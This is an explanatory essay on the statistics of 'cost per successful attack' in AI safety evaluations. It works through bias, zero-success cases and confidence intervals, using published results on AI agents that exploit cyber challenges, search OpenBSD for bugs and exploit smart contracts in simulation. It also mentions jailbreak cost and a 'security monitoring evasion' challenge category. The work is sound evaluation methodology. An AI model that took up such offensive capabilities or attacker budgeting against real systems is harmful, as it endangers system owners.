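# Cost per successful attack: ratios of random totals in AI safety evaluation

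## Three quantities that are called cost per success

Cost per successful attack measures how many dollars, tokens or queries an attacker needs for each attack that works. Evaluators report it for attacks by AI systems, such as an agent trying to break into a test network, and for attacks on AI systems using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, evaluators usually divide the total amount used by the number of successes.

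Evaluators want such a figure because a low success rate can look more reassuring than it should. *When Success Rates Mislead*, published by the AI security firm Irregular in December 2025, argues for it with an example. If an agent solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, someone who keeps trying will spend $100 on average for one success, and many attackers can afford that.

Chance affects both the total cost and the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent against one target ten times. Each run, or attempt, costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If three attempts succeed, the evaluator divides the total cost of $10 by 3 and reports $3.33 per success. The next day, the evaluator repeats all ten attempts with the same agent and target, gets two successes, and reports $5. On the third day, five attempts succeed and the reported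 cost is $2. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a statistics library for model evaluations, describes an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. Cost per success has three candidates for that quantity, which in this example equal $3.33, about $4.17 and $1.

### The long-run cost per success

The expectation of a random quantity is its average over all possible values, with each value weighted by its probability. An attempt in the example has an expected cost of $1. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and its expected number of successes is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The long-run cost per success is the expected cost of an attempt divided by its success probability:

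$1 / 0.3 = $3.33

As the evaluator adds attempts, the average cost per attempt stays at $1 and the share of successes settles near 0.3, so the reported ratio settles near $3.33. Statisticians call this ratio a ratio of means, because dividing both totals by the number of attempts turns them into averages without changing the ratio.

The same number is also the amount an attacker should expect to spend up to and including the first success, which matters more to the attacker. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer derive the equivalent result in *Great Expectations*, a section of an MIT mathematics textbook, for a program that crashes with a fixed probability each hour. The same argument applies here. Let T be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes the first attempt. It fails with probability 0.7, in which case the attacker should expect to need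 T more attempts. So T = 1 + 0.7 T, which gives T = 1/0.3, or 3.33 attempts at $1 each. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success probability stays the same.

Irregular calls this quantity "Expected Cost per Success" and estimates it by dividing total cost by the number of successes. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that span several turns of conversation, divides average effort per request by the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. It calls the result the "expected cost per successful jailbreak". The word "expected" is correct for an attacker who retries until something works, but a reader could easily think it refers to the average of the figure the evaluator reports, which is a different number.

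### The expectation of the reported ratio

If many evaluators each ran the same ten attempts and reported a ratio, the total cost would always be $10, so the average of their ratios would depend only on how the number of successes, K, varies. K follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k successes is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten attempts succeed, times 0.3^k, times 0.7^(10 − k).

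| Successes | Probability | Reported cost per success | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | none | – |
| 1 | 12.1% | $10.00 | $1.211 |
| 2 | 23.3% | $5.00 | $1.167 |
| 3 | 26.7% | $3.33 | $0.889 |
| 4 | 20.0% | $2.50 | $0.500 |
| 5 | 10.3% | $2.00 | $0.206 |
| 6 | 3.7% | $1.67 | $0.061 |
| 7 to 10 | 1.1% | $1.43 to $1.00 | $0.015 |

The last column adds up to about $4.05. Its entries cover only the 97.18% of evaluations with at least one success, so the average among those is

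E[10/K | K > 0] = 4.05 / 0.9718 ≈ $4.17

where E stands for expectation and the bar reads "given that". Audenaert (2008), in *Inverse moments of univariate discrete distributions via the Poisson expansion*, traces work on sums of this kind back to 1945 and earlier. They are exact but become unwieldy as the number of attempts grows, and much of that literature looks for shortcuts.

The difference between $4.17 and $3.33 is a bias, which is the expectation of an estimate minus the quantity the evaluator wants to know. Here it is $0.83, or 25% of the long-run figure. Among evaluations with at least one success, overestimates are hardly more common than underestimates, but they tend to be further off. About 35% of all evaluations report $5 or $10, and almost exactly as many report $2.50 or less. An evaluation with two successes, one fewer than the average of three, reports $5, which is $1.67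 too high. An evaluation with four successes reports $2.50, which is only $0.83 too low. Those two reports average $3.75, although the two counts average three.

This is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. When a graph curves upward, as the graph of 10/K does, the average of its heights is at least as large as its height at the average. Lehman and colleagues show the effect with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and 1 divided by 3.5 is 0.286, but the average of 1 divided by the roll is 49/120, or 0.408. The gap disappears when the count does not vary, and in a few other situations. *When Moments of Ratios are Ratios of Moments* (2001) describes one, where the ratio is statistically independent of its denominator. The ten-attempt evaluation is nearly the opposite case, because with total cost fixed at $10, the number of successes completely determines the ratio.

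More attempts shrink the bias. At the same price and success probability, the average reported cost per success is $3.42 with 100 attempts and $3.34 with 1,000. *TRACE* remarks that the cost per success is independent of how many requests the evaluators try, because that number cancels out of the formula. This is true of the long-run value, but the average reported value and the scatter around it both depend on the number of requests.

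The variance is the basic measure of scatter. It is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expectation. The outcome of one attempt has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the original units. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the whole evaluation. The share of successes in ten attempts has a standard error of √(0.21/10), about 0.145, against a true share of 0.3. The reported cost per success has a standard error of $2.45 among evaluations with at least one success. This standard error is nearly three times the bias, so nobody could detect the bias from a single report.

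A real evaluator does not know the 0.3 and has to estimate the standard error from the same ten attempts. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this method usually produces error bars that are much too narrow on small benchmarks, meaning those with fewer than a few hundred data points. Ten attempts is well below that threshold.

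### Evaluations with no success

That calculation needed the condition "at least one success". In 2.8% of evaluations (0.7 to the tenth power), all ten attempts fail, and the ratio is $10 divided by zero. If an evaluator leaves that result undefined, the average over all evaluations is undefined too. If the evaluator counts it as infinite, because no amount spent so far has bought a success, the average is infinite, however rare the result is. Larger samples therefore do not remove the problem in principle. With 100 attempts, the chance of no success is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and the unconditional expectation is still infinite or undefined. The delta method, which approximates the bias and standard error of a ratio, does not solve the problem either. Carnegie Mellon's *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* starts from the assumption that a denominator that is a count has no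 chance of being zero.

Any statement about the average of the reported ratio therefore needs either a condition, such as "given at least one success", or a convention for what to report when there are no successes. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (Wei, He and Tong, 2020) studies such conventions under the name of the zero-event problem. It deals with attempts divided by successes, which is the ratio in the example when each attempt costs $1. One common remedy adds a small constant c to both numbers, so that the evaluator reports (10 + c)/(K + c) and never divides by zero.

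The average depends heavily on the constant c. With c = 1, an evaluation with no success yields $11, and the average over all evaluations is $3.27, slightly below the long-run figure. With c = 0.5 the average is $3.96. With c = 0.01 it is about $32, nearly all of it from the 2.8% of evaluations with no success. Wei and colleagues prove that the average grows without limit as c shrinks towards zero, and that some value of c between 0 and 1 removes the bias exactly (about 0.92 here, by their approximation). That value depends on the success probability, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

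Conditions and conventions both do worse when successes are rare. Wei and colleagues give the case of ten attempts, each with a success probability of 0.02. At $1 an attempt, the long-run cost per success is $50. The add-one convention averages just under $10, which is 80% too low. Conditioning on at least one success gives an average of $9.55, since ten attempts can never yield a ratio above $10. The bias can therefore run in either direction. The reported ratio is too high on average in the original example, but far too low in this one because 82% of evaluations have no successes and are dropped. Some evaluators avoid a point estimate in that situation. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) prints a statistical lower bound with a ">" sign.

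### The average cost of the successful attempts

The third quantity is the average cost of the successful attempts, ignoring the failures. Every attempt in the example costs $1, so this average is $1 at any success probability above zero.

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, use this quantity in a comparison of coding agents on an ordinary software task. They compute costs only over runs that completed the task, and where a combination of agent and model has no completed run they mark its cost as undefined. Their reason is that the question of what a job cost has no answer if nobody did the job. That is sensible for their purpose, and they report the money lost on failures separately. An attacker, however, pays for the failures too. The long-run figure is the cost of one success plus the cost of the failures that come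 with it on average. At a success probability of 0.3 there are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 failures for each success, so

$1 + 2.33 × $1 = $3.33

In practice, failures and successes seldom cost the same. In the runs that Alier Forment and colleagues measured, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. Covariance measures how cost and success vary together. It is the average, over all attempts, of the product of two differences: the attempt's cost minus the average cost, and its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the average outcome. A positive covariance means that cost and success tend to rise together, and a negative one means that they tend to move in opposite directions.

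If a successful attempt instead costs $0.65 and a failed one $1.15, the expected cost of an attempt is still 0.3 × $0.65 + 0.7 × $1.15 = $1, and the long-run cost per success is still $3.33. The covariance between an attempt's cost and its success, which was zero when every attempt cost the same, is now −0.105. The average cost of the successful attempts falls from $1 to $0.65, while the expectation of the reported ratio, given at least one success, rises from $4.17 to $4.29. An evaluator who switched measures without saying so could therefore report a cheaper or more expensive attack from the same runs.

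NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to define explicitly which measure they are using even for plain accuracy scores, because different measures need different methods for estimating uncertainty. This advice matters more for cost per success, where the three quantities differ by a factor of four even in this mild example. The evaluator's choice should depend on whether the reader is pricing a persistent attacker, a fixed batch of attempts or a single finished job.

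## Irregular's cyber challenges and Anthropic's OpenBSD search: counting the failed runs

In a December 2025 article, Irregular argued for Expected Cost per Success using results from two of its own cyber challenges. In each challenge, an agent built on a leading AI model tries to reach a fixed objective, such as compromising a system. Irregular runs the agent many times because the model's output varies, and each run ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a step limit. The article must have come out on or after December 11, because a footnote cites cost figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the developer's safety report for the model, which was published that day.

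| Challenge | Share of runs that succeeded | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successes only | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (a wrongly used scheme) | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network (lateral movement and use of a 1-day) | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Lateral movement means moving between machines inside a network, and a 1-day is a flaw that is already public. Successful runs cost less because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the iteration limit. Irregular set that limit at 100 for the cryptography challenge and 1,000 for the network challenge, which explains part of the difference in price between the two.

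Counting only the successful runs puts the cost of the network challenge at $7.15, which is 135 times too low. Dividing the cost of a successful run by the success rate is also wrong, because it accounts for how many runs failed but not for what those runs cost. This method gives $169 for the cryptography challenge and $172 for the network challenge, although one actually costs more than four times as much as the other.

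### Why a persistent attacker pays the ratio of means

As in the ten-attempt example, a persistent attacker pays for one success and, on average, (1 − p)/p failures, where p is the success probability. If a successful run costs c_S on average and a failed one c_F, the expected bill is

(1 − p)/p × c_F + c_S = [(1 − p) × c_F + p × c_S] / p

The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a run, counting both successes and failures, so the bill equals the long-run cost per success even when successful and failed runs cost different amounts.

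Irregular's figures for the cryptography challenge can be used to check the expected cost per success. If the 1.7% of runs that succeed cost $2.87 on average and all runs together average $3.81, the failed runs must average (3.81 − 0.017 × 2.87)/0.983, or $3.83. The attacker should expect 0.983/0.017 = 57.8 failures before a success. These cost about $221, and the successful run brings the total to $224. On the network challenge, a failed run averages $41.61, nearly six times as much as a successful one, and the 23 expected failures cost about $959. Failures account for about 99% of the expected cost on both challenges.

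The general result behind this is Wald's identity, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose that the costs of successive attempts, C₁, C₂ and so on, are independent and follow the same distribution. After each attempt the attacker decides whether to stop, using only what has happened so far. If N is the number of attempts the attacker ends up making, and its expectation is finite, then

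E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N] = E[N] × E[C]

For an attacker who stops at the first success, E[N] = 1/p, and the right-hand side becomes E[C]/p.

The expected total is E[C] times the expected number of attempts, even though the last attempt is always a success and so tends to be cheaper than average. The attacker makes the tenth attempt only if the first nine failed, but those nine results don't affect what the tenth will cost, so its expected cost before it begins is still E[C]. The same is true of every attempt the attacker begins. The failed attempts tend to cost slightly more than average, which offsets the cheaper success at the end.

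An attacker with many targets starts again after each success, so the attempts fall into cycles that each end in one success and cost E[C]/p on average. The renewal-reward theorem states that a quantity which builds up over independent, repeated cycles grows in the long run at a rate equal to its expected amount per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle. Here a cycle contains one success and lasts 1/p attempts on average, so in the long run the attacker averages p successes and E[C] in spending per attempt. Total spending divided by total successes therefore approaches E[C]/p, so the average cost per success is the same whether an attacker needs one success or hundreds.

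An evaluator who fixes the number of runs in advance still gets a biased estimate, as in the ten-attempt example. Running until a fixed number of successes, such as five, avoids the bias. The expected number of runs is then 5/p, so by Wald's identity the total cost divided by five has an expectation of exactly E[C]/p. However, this design has an open-ended budget. At a success rate of 1.7%, five successes would take 294 runs and $1,121 on average, and the evaluation would never end on a challenge that the model cannot solve.

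### How much a single attacker might spend

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost of succeeding is manageable despite a low success rate. The average cost alone is a weak basis for that judgement when the attacker needs only one success, because the actual cost of getting one varies so much.

An attacker with $224 can afford 58 runs at the cryptography challenge. All 58 fail with probability 0.983^58, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. In general, n runs produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. Solving for n gives the number of runs, and therefore the budget, needed for a given chance of success. The budgets below assume every run costs the average price and allow fractions of a run.

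| Chance of at least one success | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $154 | $655 |
| 90% | $512 | $2,177 |
| 95% | $666 | $2,833 |
| 99% | $1,023 | $4,355 |

Half of all attackers would solve the cryptography challenge for $154 or less, compared with an average of $224. An unlucky minority pulls the average up, and about 13% would spend more than twice the average. The standard deviation is about $222, nearly as large as the average. These proportions hold for any small success probability. The median is about 0.7 times the average, and a 95% chance of success takes a budget of about three times the average. A reader can therefore convert a published cost per success into a budget, as long as the attempts are independent.

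Other evaluators have proposed reporting such budgets directly. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes setting a target score and reporting the smallest expenditure that reaches it. This measure is finite only if the model can reach the target. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead compares security agents at fixed cost levels, on hacking challenges and defensive investigations, where the usual measure would be best-case success under a generous budget. For someone protecting one system, the chance that an attacker with $200 gets in is more useful to know than the attacker's average cost.

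The average predicts spending much better for an attacker with many targets. A hundred successes on problems like the cryptography challenge would cost $22,400 on average, with a standard deviation of about $2,220, or 10% of that average. Irregular mainly has this kind of attacker in mind, a group with limited resources that tries many systems and does not mind failing on most of them.

All of these budgets are calculated as if the 1.7% success rate were known. Irregular does not report how many runs that rate is based on, but says evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred. A hundred runs at that rate would yield one or two successes, too few to estimate even the $224 precisely.

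### When to give up on a run

Failed runs account for almost all of the cost, so the result depends heavily on when the evaluator cuts them off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular studied this using limits far above the usual ones, of 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* plots cost per success against the limit for difficult challenges. As the limit increases, the cost falls at first because the evaluator pays for fewer runs that stop before they could succeed. It then rises because the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it cannot solve.

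A low token limit can also make a solvable task look impossible. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit were still cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60.

For the network challenge, Irregular's published averages are enough to show that a lower limit would have cut the cost per success. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average. No run can cost less than nothing, so at most half of the successful runs can have cost more than twice that average, or $14.30. (This is an instance of Markov's inequality.) Suppose an attacker abandons every run that reaches $14.30 without success. At least half of the successes remain, so the success rate is at least 2.08%, and no run costs more than $14.30:

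cost per success ≤ $14.30 / 0.0208 = $687.50

That is 29% below Irregular's figure of $965, even in the worst case. The saving would be larger if most successes came early, or if some failed runs ended before the limit. The $965 applies to an attacker who lets each run continue for up to 1,000 iterations, and an attacker who used the same model but gave up sooner would pay less.

AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several limits and looking for the lowest point on the curve. This is sensible, but it introduces its own bias when successes are few, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be low partly by luck. AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely and that the curves could shift with more data. An evaluator could choose the limit with one batch of runs and then measure the cost with a fresh batch.

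### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic published an example in which the cost per success depends almost entirely on which runs and findings the reader counts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used the company's new model to search for unknown flaws in open-source software. One target was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In each run, an agent examined the source code and either reported a bug or concluded that it had found nothing.

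A thousand runs cost under $20,000, or under $20 each on average. The most critical discovery was a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50. The search also produced "several dozen" other findings, interpreted in the table below as between three and six dozen.

| Cost counted | Successes counted | Cost per success |
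|---|---|---|
| The run that found the 27-year-old bug | That bug | under $50 |
| All thousand runs | That bug | under $20,000 |
| All thousand runs | That bug and 36 others | under $541 |
| All thousand runs | That bug and 72 others | under $274 |

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because finding the bug for $50 would have required knowing in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. Wald's identity applies if an attacker uses past results to decide when to stop, but not if the attacker can skip runs that are about to fail. Both the $50 and the $2.87 in Irregular's table exclude the cost of failed runs, but the $50 comes from one selected run. If both of Anthropic's upper bounds are close to the true amounts, the $50 is also further from the full cost. The $20,000 total is 400 times $50, while Irregular's full figure is 78 times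 the cost of a successful run.

Charging the whole $20,000 to the one bug overstates its cost, since the same money also produced several dozen other findings. The figure also depends on how the bug was chosen. Carlini and colleagues single it out because it was the most critical one found. Barring ties, every search that finds anything has exactly one most critical finding, so the cost per "most critical finding" always equals the total budget. If Anthropic had made 2,000 runs at the same price per run, this figure would have doubled to $40,000, even if the second thousand runs were just as productive as the first.

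The remedy is to define success before the search starts. An evaluator might count any flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine remotely, then divide the total cost by the number of such flaws the agents report. If only one of the OpenBSD findings met that definition, the cost per success would be just under $20,000, but that figure would rest on a single success.

Counting every finding gives the lowest price that still includes all the failures. This price measures how productive the search was, and would suit a maintainer who intends to fix everything. It is less informative about attacks, because it gives a minor flaw the same weight as the worst one, and because finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a working exploit. In another target, a program that runs virtual machines, the model found a memory-corruption bug but could not produce a working exploit for it. An attacker who needs a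 working exploit has to add the cost of developing one, including the failed attempts.

Irregular repeats the same challenge, so each run has the same chance of success. In the OpenBSD search, Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to concentrate on a different file. The model had first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the agents began with the most promising. Another thousand runs would have to move down the list or return to files already searched, so the next finding would probably cost more than the past average. Because the chance of success changes between runs, neither Wald's identity nor the renewal-reward theorem applies in the simple form above.

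Even the number of successes can change after the search has ended. Carlini and colleagues report several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used media library, at a cost of roughly $10,000. At the time of their report, FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities these runs found, and many more were still being disclosed. Counting only fixed vulnerabilities gives about $3,333 each, and that figure drops every time the developers fix another one.

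### Attackers who cannot retry, and other limits

Irregular says that its measure does not suit every attacker. A state-backed group targeting one live system may have very few tries. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, permanently close off that line of attack, or cause a political incident. Such a group cares more about its chance of success within a handful of attempts than about the cost.

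That criterion reverses the ranking of the two challenges. An attacker limited to five attempts has an 8% chance of at least one success on the cryptography challenge and a 19% chance on the network challenge, even though the network challenge costs more than four times as much per success.

The same happens more gradually when each failure risks detection. Suppose each failed attempt at the cryptography challenge had a 5% chance of permanently closing the attack path. The probability P of ever succeeding then satisfies P = 0.017 + 0.983 × 0.95 × P, which gives P = 26%. An attacker with unlimited money would still fail about three times out of four, so a price of $224 per success would be seriously misleading.

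Changing prices are another limitation. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts with the dollar amounts. Readers can use the token counts to recalculate an old result at current prices. That corrects for cheaper tokens but not for newer models, which may also succeed more often.

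Attackers' costs also differ from the evaluator's. A sophisticated group that has already invested in tools may pay less for each attempt, while a novice who cannot reproduce the evaluator's software may pay more. Real systems have active defences and monitoring that test environments often lack, and these affect both the chance and the cost of success. Irregular recommends adding a buffer to the cost when assessing risk, because attackers may have better agents or techniques, but the size of that buffer is a matter of judgement. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the $224 but would not make the test environment more like a real network.

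### What developers print in system cards

Developers had begun to publish costs before Irregular's article appeared, though not always of the same kind. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes costs for CyberGym, a benchmark in which the model tries to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The average trial cost $1.53 and the average successful trial cost $0.81, but neither amount is a cost per success.

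In a related post, Anthropic reports that the model reproduced vulnerabilities in 66.7% of programs when it had 30 trials per task, at about $45 for each set of 30. Dividing $45 by 0.667 gives roughly $67 per program in which it succeeded, including the money spent on the third of programs where all 30 trials failed. An attacker would pay less, because they could stop at the first success. The post also gives a success rate of 28.9% under a limit of $2 per vulnerability. Dividing $1.53 by that rate would be a mistake, because the $1.53 comes from trials without the limit.

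The GPT-5.2 card has the clearest figures. In it, OpenAI defines cost per success exactly as Irregular does and publishes Irregular's results for three groups of challenges.

| Type of challenge | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 83% | $10.8 |
| Network attack simulation | 100% | $3.7 |
| Evasion of security monitoring | 73% | $12.9 |

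The costs assume GPT-5's prices. Every run in the network simulations succeeded, so the cost per success is the cost of a run. The averages for the other two groups cover only "solved challenges", so they leave out the money spent on challenges the model never solved.

Suppose an evaluator spends $100 on each of two challenges and gets 20 successes on one and none on the other. The cost per success is $5 if the evaluator counts only the solved challenge, and $10 if the evaluator counts all the spending. Leaving out unsolved challenges is another way of selecting data after seeing the results, this time by whole challenge rather than by single run. Irregular advises evaluators to state how much they spent on a challenge before giving up on it, but OpenAI does not report that amount in the card.

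OpenAI gave less information about cost in two later cards. The section on Irregular's tests in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 reports success counts and rates but no costs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds only that the average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, Irregular estimated GPT-6 Astra's API cost "per successful solution" at roughly one-third of GPT-5.6 Sol's across all its benchmarks, assuming the same price per token. Neither comparison includes a dollar amount.

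It is also unclear which quantity fell to a third. The card's wording suggests total cost divided by successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, however, states that "successful runs" were substantially less expensive, which sounds like the average cost of the successful attempts alone. That statement concerns FrontierCyber, a benchmark of attacks on real software and hardware, on which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. If both models had spent the same amount on the whole benchmark, Astra's cost per solved challenge would have been 34/86, or 40%, of Sol's, even if the average cost of a successful run had not changed. A drop in the cost of successful runs would instead mean that Astra used fewer tokens when it succeeded. Total spending and the number of successful runs for each model would show how much of the improvement came from each source.

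## The smart-contract scan: an average over two successes

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the total cost, the number of attempts and the number of successes for a search in which almost every attempt failed. They did the work through MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their agents looked for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and carry out transactions automatically. A flaw can let an outsider take the money, so researchers can estimate how much an attack would take by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The group never attacked a live blockchain.

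The researchers first built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The benchmark cannot show whether such attacks are profitable, because every contract in it has a known flaw, while a real attacker also pays to search contracts that turn out to have none.

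To measure profit, Xiao and colleagues turned to recent contracts with no known flaws. They started with about 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that followed a standard token format, had traded in September, had verified source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Two agents, one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5, each made one attempt per contract and found the same two flaws. The published costs are for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two.

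| Quantity | GPT-5 scan |
|---|---|
| Contracts scanned | 2,849 |
| Total API cost | $3,476 |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.22 |
| Flaws found | 2 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average net profit per exploit | $109 |

The $1,738 cost per flaw is a ratio of means, and it includes the cost of the 2,847 attempts that found nothing. Xiao and colleagues describe their costs as a rough upper bound, since an attacker could skip unpromising contracts with better filters. A filter that removed half the contracts and kept both flaws would halve the cost per flaw to $869.

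They also expect costs to fall as models use fewer tokens. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2%, from which they conclude that an attacker can get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same budget as six months earlier. That does not follow for a scan like theirs, where almost all attempts fail, because the failed attempts would also have to become cheaper or rarer. If the two successful attempts cost the average $1.22 each, making them free would save $2.44 out of $3,476.

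Newer tests do not provide a replacement for the $1,738 figure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 12 smart-contract exploits reported since the start of the year. With eight attempts at each, the model reproduced all 12, for $35 million in simulated revenue, but the results for this benchmark do not include costs. *CyberChainBench* (June 2026) reports costs ranging from $0.05 per case when DeepSeek V4 looks for flaws to $21.86 per case when Gemini writes repairs. Neither task is exploitation, and because the contracts are already known to have flaws, the cost per case excludes the cost of searching for vulnerable contracts.

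### The range around $1,738

The reported cost would have been $1,159 with one more success and $3,476 with one fewer. To judge how much the number of successes could vary, an evaluator can treat it as a Poisson variable. The Poisson distribution describes the number of successes in many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success. It depends only on the expected number of successes, λ, and the probability of exactly k successes is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Even if the chance of success differs between contracts, the total is still close to Poisson as long as every chance is small, and λ is the sum of the individual chances.

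The total cost varies far less than the count. Even if the standard deviation of a single attempt's cost were as large as the $1.22 average, the total would have a standard deviation of only about $65, or 2%. A Poisson count with a mean of two has a standard deviation of √2, or 71% of the mean. The calculations below therefore treat the $3,476 total as fixed.

The exact 95% interval for λ leaves out values that would make a count of two too surprising. At the lower end, 0.242, the chance of two or more successes is 2.5%. At the upper end, 7.22, the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing the cost by each end gives the interval for the long-run cost per success:

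$3,476 / 7.22 ≈ $480 and $3,476 / 0.242 ≈ $14,400

The upper figure is 30 times the lower one. The "rough upper bound" of $1,738 allows for better filters but not for this uncertainty.

The same method works for other evaluations with many independent attempts, rare successes and a fairly stable total cost. The last two columns of the table below are multiples of the reported cost per success.

| Successes | 95% interval for the expected number | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
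|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.18 × | 39.5 × |
| 2 | 0.242 to 7.22 | 0.28 × | 8.3 × |
| 3 | 0.619 to 8.77 | 0.34 × | 4.8 × |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 0.43 × | 3.1 × |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 0.54 × | 2.1 × |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 0.65 × | 1.6 × |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.82 × | 1.2 × |

If the 1.7% success rate on Irregular's cryptography challenge came from two successes in 118 runs, for example, the interval around its cost of $224 per success would be about $62 to $1,850.

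For the smart contracts, the interval applies to a new batch, such as the contracts that developers deploy over the next six months. If the scan were repeated on the same 2,849 contracts, the count would probably vary less, since two different models found the same two flaws. An attacker planning the next scan needs the wider interval, and even that may be too narrow because contracts can share a flaw. Successes then come in clusters, and the count varies more than a Poisson variable would.

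### How the bias depends on the expected count

With ten attempts, the reported ratio was on average 25% too high when the success probability was 0.3 and about 80% too low when it was 0.02. The direction changed because the expected number of successes fell from three to 0.2.

Let B be the fixed total cost and K the Poisson number of successes. The long-run cost per success is B/λ. Among evaluations with at least one success, the average reported cost is B × E[1/K | K ≥ 1]. Dividing the second by the first cancels B and leaves a ratio that depends only on λ:

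R(λ) = λ × E[1/K | K ≥ 1] = λ/(e^λ − 1) × (λ + λ²/(2 × 2!) + λ³/(3 × 3!) + …)

At λ = 1, the series is 1 + 1/4 + 1/18 + 1/96 and so on, which sums to 1.318. Dividing by e − 1, or 1.718, gives 0.767, so the average reported cost is 23% too low. Grab published values of E[1/K | K ≥ 1] for the US National Bureau of Standards in 1952, in *Tables of E(1/X) for Positive Bernoulli and Poisson Variables*. Calculating the series directly gives the same values. The table below applies the results to scans that cost $3,476 each.

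| Expected successes | Chance of no success | Long-run cost per success | Average reported cost, given a success | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | $6,952 | $3,055 | 56% too low |
| 1 | 37% | $3,476 | $2,666 | 23% too low |
| 1.5 | 22% | $2,317 | $2,315 | 0.1% too low |
| 2 | 14% | $1,738 | $2,004 | 15% too high |
| 3 | 5% | $1,159 | $1,504 | 30% too high |
| 4 | 2% | $869 | $1,146 | 32% too high |
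| 5 | 0.7% | $695 | $896 | 29% too high |
| 10 | under 0.01% | $348 | $393 | 13% too high |
| 20 | under 0.01% | $174 | $184 | 6% too high |

Jensen's inequality raises the average reported cost. Dropping the evaluations with no successes lowers it, because the remaining evaluations have more successes on average than the full set.

The two effects separate exactly. Among evaluations with at least one success, the average count is m = λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), so

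R(λ) = (1 − e^(−λ)) × (m × E[1/K | K ≥ 1])

The first factor is the chance of at least one success. It comes from dropping the failed evaluations and is always below 1. The second is the effect of Jensen's inequality and is always above 1. At λ = 0.5 the product is 0.393 × 1.117 = 0.44, so dropping the failed evaluations has the larger effect. At λ = 3 it is 0.950 × 1.366 = 1.30, so Jensen's inequality has the larger effect. The two cancel almost exactly at λ = 1.5.

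When successes are very rare, nearly every evaluation with any successes has exactly one, so its cost per success equals its whole budget. With one success, a $3,476 scan would have a cost per success of $3,476 whether the long-run cost was $70,000 or $700,000.

An evaluator with two successes cannot tell which row of the table applies. Correcting the average bias means dividing $1,738 by 1.153 if λ is 2, which gives $1,507, or by 0.767 if λ is 1, which gives $2,266. Both values of λ are well inside the 95% interval. The delta method's approximate correction does not help choose between them, because with a fixed total cost it always corrects for an upward bias.

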